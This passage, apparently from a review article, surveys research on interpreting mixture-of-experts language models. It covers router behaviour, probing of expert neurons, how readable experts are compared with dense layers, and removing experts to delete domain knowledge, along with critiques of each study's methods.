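where sᵢ(x) is expert i's router score and τᵢ(x) is the k-th highest score among the other experts. The router picks an expert when its margin is positive. With scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1 and two experts per token, the second expert has a margin of 0.9 and the third has −0.9. Lasy and colleagues estimated how much of the margin each active feature supplied, and favored features that supplied more when the router picked the expert than when it did not.

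For each expert they took the 20 most predictive features and sorted the features' labels into about 50 clusters by meaning. A single domain would put all 20 into one cluster. If the 20 fell at random into 50 equally large clusters, they would occupy

50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters on average. The actual averages were 11.3 in layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Experts are therefore more coherent than chance but far from confined to one subject. One expert handled both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

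The result is evidence against narrow specialists, but the scale somewhat exaggerates the contrast. With 50 clusters, a broad subject such as medicine could span several, so even a true medical expert might score above 1. The chance figure also assumes that clusters are equal in size. If their sizes differed, random features would occupy fewer clusters, and the experts would look closer to chance.

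Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral analysis on GPT-OSS-20B, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by that source's share of all tokens. Most of these ratios were close to or below 1, but a few experts had much higher ratios for code or scientific papers.

This helps explain apparently contrary evidence from *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026), which reports domain-specific experts in ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. An expert can receive unusually many tokens from one domain and still process mostly tokens from other domains. If code makes up 10% of the text and an expert receives three times that share, 30% of its tokens are code and 70% are something else. Editing that expert may be a good first step toward improving the model's coding, but it is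 a poor way to change coding alone.

### Why unrelated inputs might share an expert

A linear router can easily send unrelated inputs to the same expert. Suppose one feature marks C++ directives and another, perpendicular to it, marks spices. If an expert's row in the router matrix has a weight of 3 along both, the expert's score rises by 3 when either feature is active at strength 1. The two kinds of hidden state remain far apart, which is consistent with the limit derived by Wang and colleagues.

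Lasy and colleagues propose two reasons why training might favor such combinations. One is that an expert has limited capacity, and features that are often active together interfere with each other if they share it. C++ directives and spices almost never appear together, so an expert can hold separate computations for both with little risk of confusing them. Two features of medical text would interfere more often, so training might favor placing them in different experts.

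The other proposed cause is load balancing. If a batch comes mostly from a few subjects and every expert must receive its share, the router has to spread each subject over many experts. Over many batches, each expert receives inputs from many subjects. Wang and colleagues derived a similar mechanism, but theirs concerns which features the router ignores rather than how a subject is spread.

Neither cause has been tested directly yet. For OLMoE, the balancing argument also needs the assumption that the training software balanced the load within smaller portions of each batch. A whole batch held about four million tokens, enough for a thousand documents of 4,000 tokens each, and should include many subjects. A researcher could separate the causes by training otherwise identical models, some balanced over small groups of text and others over large ones. If the fragments persisted in models balanced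 over large, varied groups, interference would become the more likely explanation.

Single experts may also be the wrong unit to inspect. A layer that picks 8 of 64 experts has about 4.4 billion possible combinations, and a combination can be distinctive even if none of its experts is. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Specialization through Collaboration* that specialization arises from experts that are active together across all layers. This could help inspection, but it makes it harder to edit one combination without affecting others, because each expert belongs to many combinations.

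### Predicting the route from a description

An expert can be described even when its inputs vary. For each of an expert's 45 most predictive features, Lasy and colleagues gave a language model examples of text in which the feature was active, some of which went to the expert and some of which did not. The model wrote a description of when the router picks the expert. A second language model used the description to judge 100 new passages per expert, 15 of which contained tokens that had reached that expert.

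They scored the judgments by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged passages that really belong to the expert) and recall (the share of the expert's passages that were flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Flagging every passage would score 0.26. The average scores were as follows, with higher values better.

| Basis of the prediction | GPT-OSS-20B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
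| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description from the passages where the expert's output is strongest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Description from autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Features gave the best descriptions at every depth tested. On GPT-OSS-20B, one version averaged a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. For a typical expert, that means finding about 10 of its 15 passages and wrongly flagging about 11 of the other 85. In a small trial, human judges agreed with the language model about as often as they agreed with one another, so the scores are probably some indication of how well people could use the descriptions.

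This is the closest work so far to the prediction test that inspection requires, and its results are mixed. The descriptions are clearly informative, but on GPT-OSS-20B more than half of the passages they pick out are wrong. They also have to be long, and going from 25 to 45 features added about 90 tokens to the average description but only 0.03 to the score. The best descriptions depend on a sparse autoencoder, which also works on dense models, so the division into experts has not replaced the usual methods of interpretation.

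Part of the loss comes from describing the pattern in words. When Lasy and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict each token's experts directly from the active features, it scored 0.73 in a middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B and 0.74 in one of OLMoE. In the same test, predictions from token identity alone scored 0.30 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.56 for OLMoE. Token identity is thus a much better predictor of the route in OLMoE, another sign that the answer to the 2024 dispute depends on the model. Routing also depends on many features at once. In layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B, the classifier scored 0.28 with one active feature per token and 0.79 with all 128.

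### Overlapping directions

Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, examined whether different experts' inputs occupy different parts of the space of hidden states. They studied three layers in each of six models, including OLMoE, Mixtral and Qwen3. For each expert, they found the 128 directions along which its inputs varied most, which span a subspace as two directions span a plane. They then divided the distance between experts' subspaces by a measure of the variety within experts, the distance between an expert's subspace and those of small neighborhoods of its own inputs.

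A ratio well above 1 would mean that experts differ from one another more than the inputs to a single expert do. The ratios ranged from 0.78 to 1.06, with a median of 0.97, so the experts did not divide the directions among themselves.

The router's boundaries can still be sharp when experts' directions are similar, just as a wall can separate two rooms that extend in the same three directions. Tian and colleagues subtracted each expert's average input before fitting its directions, so their measure cannot detect experts that handle different locations along the same directions. Some similarity is also unsurprising, because most of these models send each token to six or eight experts, and the token counts toward the directions of all of them.

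The chosen experts also fit the hidden state better than comparable sets of experts did. Using tokens that had not been used to fit the subspaces, Tian and colleagues measured how much of the hidden state lay outside the chosen experts' subspaces. They compared this with other sets of experts of the same size and similar load. The other sets left more of the hidden state outside their subspaces in all 18 layers, by a median factor of 1.28. At that ratio, if the chosen experts left out 20% of a hidden state, another set would leave out about 26%.

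Part of that advantage is expected, because each subspace describes inputs that the router had already sent to an expert, and a linear router sends similar inputs to similar experts. A new token should therefore resemble the earlier inputs of whichever experts it reaches. The result confirms that routing is consistent, but not that the chosen experts process the token better than others would.

Tian and colleagues also examined whether experts chosen together complement each other, each covering what the others miss. In OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, they added the experts one at a time in order of score. At each step, the chosen expert covered more of what remained of the hidden state than the best rejected expert did. But in all 39 combinations of layer and position, this lead was smaller when the chosen expert followed the experts that had actually preceded it than when it followed alternative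 ones. The router seems to pick several experts that suit the same aspects of a token, as one would expect if it scores each expert separately.

Two experts can receive inputs that vary in the same directions and compute different things from them, so this kind of overlap doesn't prove that the experts are redundant. Running the next chosen expert as well improved next-word prediction in 24 of the 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

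### Who is served and what is computed

A routing record lists the tokens an expert receives, which is most of what a trainer needs for replay. But training on a modest amount of code would affect even experts that receive little of it. For example, if an expert in GPT-OSS-20B receives 12.5% of all tokens, the average for its layer, and has a ratio of only 0.2 for code, it still receives 2.5% of code tokens, or 25 in a program of 1,000 tokens.

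Inspecting an expert requires knowing what it does with its tokens as well as which tokens it receives. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether a router groups inputs because they mean similar things or because they need similar processing. An expert that receives both C++ directives and spices might apply one operation to both, such as completing a name from a fixed list, or two unrelated operations, and its list of tokens would be the same either way. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that some experts in OLMoE receive tokens from any domain but consistently make the same few words more likely. In the last layers, experts differed sharply in the words they promoted, so an expert can have a distinctive effect even when the tokens routed to it are unremarkable.

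The record also doesn't show whether another expert would have done better. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that training computes the loss only for the experts that ran, and load balancing uses only totals, so neither gives the router information about how a rejected expert would have performed. Yoon, Wang and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router in Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, leaving every expert unchanged, and this changed how often the models solved problems from mathematics contests. The router may therefore routinely pass over an expert that would have handled a token well.

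## What experts compute, compared with dense layers

To find out what an expert does with its tokens, researchers look at the activity of its neurons and the vector it adds to the hidden state. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee did this for six MoE models and compared the results with those from six dense models. They concluded that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in dense layers, and that most experts have a role that can be described in one sentence.

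### Reading a concept from one neuron

Their method for neurons, k-sparse probing, measures how many neurons someone has to read to tell whether a token has a certain property, such as being a noun. For every neuron j in an expert or a dense layer, it computes

aⱼ = |mean of hⱼ on nouns − mean of hⱼ on other tokens|

where hⱼ is the neuron's activity. It keeps the k neurons with the largest differences and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to recognize nouns from those k activities alone. If one neuron averages 2.0 on nouns and 0.1 on other tokens, and another averages 0.9 and 0.6, a one-neuron probe uses the neuron that averages 2.0. A probe that does as well with one neuron as with 64 has found a neuron that carries the concept by itself. If it does badly with one neuron and well with 64, many neurons share the concept, which is a sign of superposition.

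Herbst and colleagues probed for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX documents, 20 features of program code and 10 surface properties such as capital letters. They collected 5,000 tokens per concept, half of which had the property, and scored the probes by F1 on a held-out quarter of the data. They trained probes on every layer of the dense models and on every expert in every layer of the MoE models. For each concept and each k, they reported the best result in the model.

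The best experts often came close to their top scores with a single neuron, while dense layers needed more neurons. The gap between experts and dense layers was largest for one-neuron probes, and it appeared for all four kinds of concept when the models had similar numbers of active parameters. OLMoE also did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model with a similar total number of parameters that uses about seven times as many parameters per token as OLMoE.

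Models that used a smaller share of their experts scored higher. Mixtral, which runs two of its eight experts, scored better than its dense counterparts but noticeably worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of 128. Herbst and colleagues concluded that sparse routing reduces superposition more than size does, which agrees with what Chaudhari and colleagues found in toy networks.

### The advantages of a larger search

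The comparison gives MoE models more chances to score well. Each OLMoE result is the best of 1,024 probes, from 16 layers with 64 experts each, while each OLMo-7B result is the best of 32, one per layer. Suppose the one-neuron scores for a concept followed the same bell curve in both models, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 32 would average about 0.80 and the best of 1,024 about 0.86, even though a typical expert would score no higher than a typical dense layer.

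Matching the total number of parameters does not remove this advantage. OLMoE has about 1.05 million neurons across its many small experts, compared with 352,000 in OLMo-7B. The trend with sparser routing has the same weakness, because the sparser models also tend to have more experts. The best score comes from 256 candidates in Mixtral and 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn about searches of this kind in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotions in photographs. They point out that common interpretability methods, including probing, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A useful control would be to repeat the search on an untrained MoE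 model, or on dense layers cut into as many arbitrary groups of neurons as the MoE model has experts.

Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. This makes sense for describing an expert in use, since its neurons don't affect other tokens, but it leaves less data. An average OLMoE expert would receive 625 of the 5,000 tokens, about 156 of them for testing. Scores from small samples vary more by chance, so the best of many scores is more likely to be high by luck.

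The filter can also upset the balance between tokens with and without the property. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are nouns, a probe that always predicts "noun" gets an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced data. Herbst and colleagues describe no step that restores the balance after filtering, so their search could pick an expert because it receives mostly nouns, whatever its neurons do. A probe on that expert would score high with one neuron and gain little from more, which is the pattern they interpret as monosemanticity.

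The paper's appendices do not resolve these problems. They compare more pairs of models and count the experts that come close to the best score for each concept, but they do not correct for the number of candidates or test experts on tokens that the router sent elsewhere.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post by pseudonymous researchers who studied 23 models, provides evidence that the filter matters. Neurons in experts looked unusually selective, meaning their strongest activity fell on few distinct tokens, but only when the researchers measured them on routed tokens. In two MoE models, the researchers then sorted the same tokens without the router, using k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar vectors. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting similar tokens together. This measure differs from the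 probes, but the result suggests that a dense layer might also look cleaner if examined on one group of similar tokens at a time.

The probing results show that an MoE model usually contains some expert with a single neuron that predicts a given concept well. That can help someone who can search all the experts, but the results are much weaker evidence about the neurons of an expert picked at random.

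### One-sentence labels

Herbst and colleagues then described whole experts. To find passages where an expert matters, they measured the size of its contribution to the hidden state,

gᵢ(x) ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

where gᵢ(x) is again the router's weight for expert i and Eᵢ(x) is the expert's output. They gave a language model 20 of the 40 passages in which this value peaked highest, together with the words that the expert made most likely at those points. The language model wrote a sentence about the expert's role. A second one used that sentence to judge ten more of the 40 passages and ten passages in which other experts in the same layer were active.

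They applied this to all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most experts had F1 scores above 0.8, and many in Qwen3-30B-A3B scored above 0.9. Accepting every passage would score 0.67, so the labels are informative, but the scores are less impressive than they would be if the baseline were zero. Some experts had very narrow functions. One completed terms from role-playing games, and another responded to the names of Iranian provinces and districts.

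The low scores often came from labels that were too narrow. One OLMoE expert received the label "Activates on specific characters to predict the second half of common abbreviations", because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e." But the expert also continued "j" with "ungle" and "N" with "issen", and it completed file paths. The label had perfect precision, but it matched only three of the ten passages that belonged to the expert.

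Herbst and colleagues did not label dense layers or groups of dense neurons in this way. They argued, plausibly, that a whole dense layer does too many things at once to have a useful label. But an OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons and a layer of OLMo-7B has 11,008, so a fairer comparison would divide the dense layer into groups of about 1,000 neurons that tend to be active together and label each group.

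### Strong outputs and ordinary ones

These labels seem to contradict *RouterInterp*, which found that the features predicting an expert's selection in layer 15 of OLMoE covered many unrelated subjects. Both studies include that layer, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. The studies probably disagree because they describe different parts of what an expert does.

Herbst and colleagues drew their examples from two million tokens, split into about 62,500 passages of 32 tokens. Because 8 of 64 experts run on each token, a typical expert is active somewhere in nearly all of these passages, and the 40 with its strongest outputs are about one in 1,560. *RouterInterp* examines why the router picks the expert at all, including the many times when the expert adds little. On OLMoE, the descriptions that Lasy and colleagues based on an expert's strongest outputs predicted its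 routing only slightly better than flagging every passage. A label can therefore describe an expert's strongest effects well but be nearly useless for predicting when the router will pick it.

The case studies by Herbst and colleagues point the same way. They sorted the model's vocabulary into up to 5,000 groups of similar words and compared each expert with the average for its layer, using

S = ½ Σ P(c) log₂(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log₂(Q(c)/M(c))

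Here P(c) is group c's share for the expert, Q(c) is its average share for the layer, and M(c) is the mean of the two. S is 0 if the expert matches the layer's average and 1 if the two have no groups in common. With only two groups, S would be about 0.15 if one group made up half of the expert's tokens and a tenth of the layer's. They calculated S once for the tokens an expert received and once for the words it promoted. The results for three OLMoE experts, using 5,000 groups, were as follows.

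| Role according to the label | Layer | Label's F1 | S, tokens received | S, words promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing braces in LaTeX formulas | 15 | 1.00 | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing game terms | 14 | 0.82 | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names | 9 | 0.88 | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The label for the closing-brace expert has a perfect score, yet Herbst and colleagues write that the expert receives "all kinds of tokens". The game expert mostly receives common words such as "and" and "of", and its distinctive effect is on the words that may follow. The names expert is more selective in its input than in its output. After studying it more closely, Herbst and colleagues concluded that it detects recurring letter patterns in names and transliterated words, so even a label that scores 0.88 can misdescribe what an expert does.

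They argue more broadly that experts are readable because most of their neurons carry one concept and because the router sends them only a coherent family of inputs. But in their data, the inputs sent to the expert that closes braces are not a coherent family. They also concluded that experts in late layers perform narrow tasks instead of covering broad subjects, because S was higher with 5,000 groups than with ten. But splitting groups more finely generally raises S, even for an expert devoted to one broad subject, so the individual labels are better evidence for narrow tasks.

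### Predicting the effect of an expert

To test the labels on new text, Herbst and colleagues picked ten experts at random from each of three OLMoE layers. A language model wrote 20 examples for each expert from its label alone, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each example had a trigger, where the expert should be active, and a target, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

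They ranked the experts in the layer by direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each one adds to the score for the target word:

A = ṽ · u

where ṽ is the expert's contribution, rescaled to approximate the model's final normalization step, and u is the vector with which the model scores the target word. In most cases the labeled expert ranked first or among the top eight. On examples written for other experts, the router did not select it at all in 80% of cases.

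Ranking in the top eight is weak evidence, because OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token and the rest contribute exactly zero. Any expert that runs and raises the target's score must therefore rank in the top eight. The 80% figure is also close to what random routing would give, since an average expert is inactive on 87.5% of tokens. The routing result is more informative. The router consistently selected the experts on examples written from their labels, so the labels do predict some of an expert's behavior on new text. But because the examples came from the labels, the test could not reveal uses that a label had left out.

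Herbst and colleagues describe the results as evidence of causal effects and recommend testing labels by removing experts, but they did not remove or change any expert themselves. Attribution also covers only the direct path from the expert to the output. If an expert adds 0.5 to the score for "room", removing it might lower the score by less, because later layers compensate, or by more, because later layers build on its contribution.

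### Paths through several layers

Some researchers accept that single experts are hard to describe and look for a better unit of analysis. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) tracked the highest-scoring expert for each token across nine middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B, using about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. They then grouped tokens that had the same top expert in all nine layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat).

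They explain this by splitting the hidden state h into two perpendicular parts,

h = h_vis + h_blind

h_blind, the part of the router's input h that is perpendicular to every row of the router's matrix, has no effect on the scores. The rest, h_vis, has at most as many dimensions as there are experts, or 32 in GPT-OSS-20B. In the middle layers of all six models studied, information about language, token identity and position was mostly in h_blind. h_vis also changed a great deal from one layer to the next, so each layer sorted tokens by something different. The coarse choices made at several layers can therefore combine to make a fine distinction between tokens.

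There are about 35 trillion possible paths through nine layers of 32 experts each, so groups of tokens that share a path are likely to be narrow. For comparison, Ye and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer using h_vis, h_blind or the whole hidden state, then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers. At least 95% of the sampled groups of each kind passed an automated interpretability check, but those based on h_blind or the whole hidden state mostly repeated a single token. Ten samples from a group contained on average 1.1 different tokens for h_blind and 1.4 for the whole hidden state, compared with 4.3 for h_vis.

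Groups based on whole hidden states were just as likely to pass the check, and researchers could build these for a dense model too. The router adds a way to find the part of the hidden state that groups different words by function. This helps with inspection, but it shows only how the model sorts tokens, not what the experts along a path compute.

*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) describes the interpretation of experts as still debated, with Herbst and colleagues on one side and, on the other, Wang and colleagues, who trace specialization to similar hidden states. The two views are partly compatible, because similar hidden states can explain which tokens reach an expert even if the expert then changes those tokens in a distinctive way.

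### How readable dense neurons are

The case for MoE models assumes that dense neurons are hard to read, and several studies from 2026 dispute this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, a dense model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits, about 90% of poles had one main job, often alongside smaller related ones. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata adds that dense and MoE models "seem roughly similar", which would give experts little advantage at the level of neurons.

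Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what one accepts as a single job. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages in general, and the essay counts this as one job. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most capable models.

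The high share of readable neurons can be consistent with the poor results of single-neuron probes in dense layers. Probing starts with a concept and looks for a neuron that detects it, while Cammarata starts with a neuron and looks for its function. A neuron that responds only to the Titanic is easy to describe, but it would be a poor noun detector because it misses almost all nouns. If a dense layer has thousands of such narrow neurons, no single one will recognize nouns in general. The task is easier for an expert that receives only a few kinds of noun. Low probe scores for broad concepts can therefore mean that neurons respond to specific things rather than to a mix of unrelated ones.

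*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in the dense model Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases.

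This resembles the expert that receives all kinds of tokens and promotes closing braces. Both are easier to understand from their outputs than from their inputs, so some of the apparent readability of experts comes from examining outputs, which can be done for dense models too. A single neuron's output is also simpler than an expert's. The neuron always adds the same vector, scaled and sometimes reversed in sign, while an expert combines the vectors of hundreds or thousands of neurons and can do different things to different tokens.

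Two other works support using neurons as the unit of analysis again. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feedforward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that models probably use superposition in the hidden state but not among feedforward neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If Linsefors is right, dense feedforward layers have little superposition for routing to remove.

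However, the most detailed recent study of neurons used an MoE model, so it isn't evidence about dense ones. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the chosen experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also generated descriptions of neurons, which a language model used to distinguish passages that a neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is easy to rule out, so this figure isn't comparable with scores from tests against similar passages.

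Using the same 2.9% limit, inneratom-ai found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs about 12% of its active neurons for each token, including the shared expert. Dense Gemma 3 models need between 37.9% for the smallest and 21.5% for the largest. By this measure, an MoE model may leave fewer neurons to inspect for a given token. But the models come from different families, and a smaller share can still mean more neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, some 20 times as many as the smallest.

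Even when neurons are readable, a single fact is usually spread across many of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these generally represent concepts related to the fact. Knowledge may be more spread out in MoE models than in dense ones. According to *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026), disabling the ten most important attention heads reduced a measure of factual recall by less than 10% in an MoE model and by more than 50% in a dense one. This experiment tested attention heads rather than experts, but it is a reason not to assume that dividing the feedforward layers puts each fact in one part of the model.

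### Building readable experts on purpose

Ordinary MoE models learn to divide inputs among experts as a side effect of predicting text, but some researchers try to design models with readable experts. Herbst and colleagues cite several attempts, including MoE-X, from *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), and *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025). Such designs need to be tested for accuracy as well as readability, because Chaudhari and colleagues' toy experts were cleaner than a dense network but less accurate.

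Another approach assigns each expert a role in advance. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, studied models that combine several kinds of data, such as a film's poster and its plot summary. Each kind of data has one expert for information found only in that data. Another expert handles information that the kinds share, and a third type handles information that appears only when they are combined. Training enforces these roles by replacing one kind of data with noise and checking how each expert's output changes. The model blends the outputs of all its experts.

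Kim and colleagues suspected that experts with different roles might still represent the data in much the same way. They added a penalty for overlap, in one version the average over pairs of experts of

(ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)²

where ẑᵢ is expert i's internal representation of the input, scaled to length one. The penalty is 0 for perpendicular representations and 1 for identical ones.

They then tested whether explanations of the model's predictions were faithful, meaning that the input features ranked as important affected the answer. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted answer's score when the top features are masked, and sufficiency is the fall when only those features are kept. A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For example, if the score falls from 0.9 to 0.4 without the top features and to 0.8 with only those features, comprehensiveness is 0.5 and sufficiency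 is 0.1.

Reducing overlap improved faithfulness on all three datasets and preserved accuracy. Kim and colleagues saw similar trends in an ordinary MoE model without assigned roles. They conclude that assigning roles alone may not make explanations faithful. For each dataset and type of penalty, they tried 18 strengths and kept the one with the best faithfulness on validation data, but they made no such selection for the baseline. Testing on separate data and averaging over three training runs limit the advantage this gave the penalized models, but may not remove it.

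The main comparison varies how much the experts overlap but keeps their roles the same, so it doesn't measure how much the roles themselves help. The faithfulness scores also apply to explanations of which inputs mattered to the whole model. Those explanations add up the evidence from all the experts, so they could score well even if one expert's role name were misleading.

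## Removing chosen parts

Herbst and colleagues described what experts do without removing any of them. Removing a part tests its role more directly. It is also the simplest kind of edit, because it doesn't require writing a new fact into the network. If a part holds the knowledge for one kind of input, removing it should make the model worse on that kind of input and leave its performance on everything else unchanged. This is easiest to check when researchers decide before training which data each part will learn from.

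### One expert per dataset

In an early test, *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) replaced every feedforward layer of a transformer with eight experts, one for each source of text. During training, a document's source determined its expert in every layer, so there was no router to train. The attention layers and token embeddings still learned from all eight sources.

New text may have no label, so the finished model can blend its experts, weighting each by how well it has predicted the text so far. If all the experts start with equal weights, and the medical expert gives the text nine times the probability that the news expert does while the others give it almost none, the medical expert's weight is about 0.9 and the news expert's is about 0.1.

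Gururangan and colleagues then disabled one expert at a time and measured perplexity on that expert's source. For comparison, they trained models from scratch with old books in place of that source.

| Source | All experts | Expert disabled | Never trained on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
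| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Reddit comments | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |

Measured by training loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, disabling the expert undid 71% to 91% of the benefit of training on the source in six of the eight cases. The rest of the benefit presumably remained in the shared layers and the other experts. In the other two cases, web pages and news articles, the model with a disabled expert did worse than one that had never seen the source. Some of the damage must therefore come from the expert's absence, since the other layers had learned to work with it.

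These results cover only the source whose expert was disabled. If the model uses one expert per document, disabling an expert cannot affect the other sources, but if it blends experts, it can. For Reddit text, one model gave weights of about 80% to the Reddit expert, 11% to the web expert and 8% to the news expert, so disabling the web expert would also change its predictions for Reddit.

Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that disabling an expert does not guarantee that the model has forgotten the source, because the shared layers also learned from it. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, solved this problem by freezing the shared layers. They started with a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text. Each data owner copied the model's feedforward layers, giving each layer two identical experts. The owner then froze one copy and all the attention layers, and trained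 only the other copy and its row of the router matrix on private data. The final model combines the public expert with all the owners' experts and router rows.

Experts trained separately can work together because each was trained to run alongside the frozen public expert. In a test with four experts, a version without this training averaged 38.8 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for the version with it. The full model has eight experts, one public and seven for sources such as news, code and mathematics, and uses four per token.

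Removing an owner's expert and router row leaves exactly the model that the developers would have built if that owner had never taken part. This is a much stronger result than a rise in perplexity, and it holds because each owner's parameters are separate, which also protects unrelated regions during training. It may not hold if the developers take an optional last step that Shi and colleagues describe, which tunes the whole router on public texts resembling the private ones. A classifier trained on the private data chooses those texts, so the remaining router rows can carry a slight trace of an owner who leaves.

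Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its scores on other tasks. The model can still write news without the news data, though. The public model, whose training text excluded news, scored 76.0 on the news task, compared with 80.7 for the full model.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether private data could be extracted from models. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how often at least one of ten continuations nearly reproduced the original. The rate was 1.6% for a dense model trained on the documents, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert and 0.1% for the public model, which had never seen them. Complete removal would therefore lower the rate to about that of the public model, not to zero, because some documents have predictable continuations. A test of forgetting should compare the edited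 model with one that never had the data.

Keeping the data separate lowers quality somewhat. With four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 after router tuning. An ordinary MoE model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computation, but 51.5 when it had twice as much and could use all the text.

### Many small experts

In DEMix and FlexOlmo, the editor can remove only what someone thought to separate before training. In other designs, the model learns its own division, with so many experts that each can be narrow. *Mixture of A Million Experts* (2024) describes experts with one neuron each and a fast way to search them using product keys. Each expert corresponds to a pair of keys, one from each of two lists, so two lists of 1,000 keys can address a million experts. But every expert still needs its own weights, and Park and colleagues calculate that a million of them would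 take 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers.

Their model, Monet, builds the experts themselves from pairs. In one version, expert (i, j) computes

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

where Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to the first half of the expert and Vⱼ and cⱼ to the second. With 512 halves of each kind, a layer has 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible experts but stores only 1,024 halves. The other version splits experts down the middle, so that each half has some of the neurons. In both, an expert shares one of its halves with 1,022 other experts. Deleting an expert therefore means blocking a combination, and the weights that formed it stay in the network.

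To delete a subject from a model with 1.4 billion parameters, Park and colleagues blocked every expert whose routing probability for that subject was at least twice as high as for any other. These made up about 2.2% of the experts on average. They tested the model on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions that they sorted into 14 subjects. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points on the deleted subject, and by an average of at most 0.5 points on the others.

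The damage is selective, but the model's accuracy before deletion was too low for this to be a demanding test. It ranged from 25% to 48%, and guessing among four answers gives 25%. In chemistry, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 24.1%, about the level of guessing, so it could hardly have fallen further. Mathematics started at 25.3%, so its drop to 22.2% can hardly measure lost knowledge. The engineering category has only 145 questions, and its drop of 4.1 points is a difference of six questions.

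Park and colleagues ran similar deletions on three other models, where the damage spread more widely. In OLMoE, no expert met their twofold criterion for any subject, so they removed the expert that each subject activated most often. Biology accuracy fell by 1.7 points without the biology expert and by 6.7 without the chemistry expert. In a dense Llama-style model similar in size to Monet, they suppressed about 6% of the neurons per subject. This was nearly three times the share of experts they removed from Monet, so some of the extra damage may come from removing more. In the third model, Gemma 2, inserting sparse autoencoders lowered the average score on eight benchmarks from 57.1% to as little as 33.7%, depending on where they were inserted, even before any features were suppressed.

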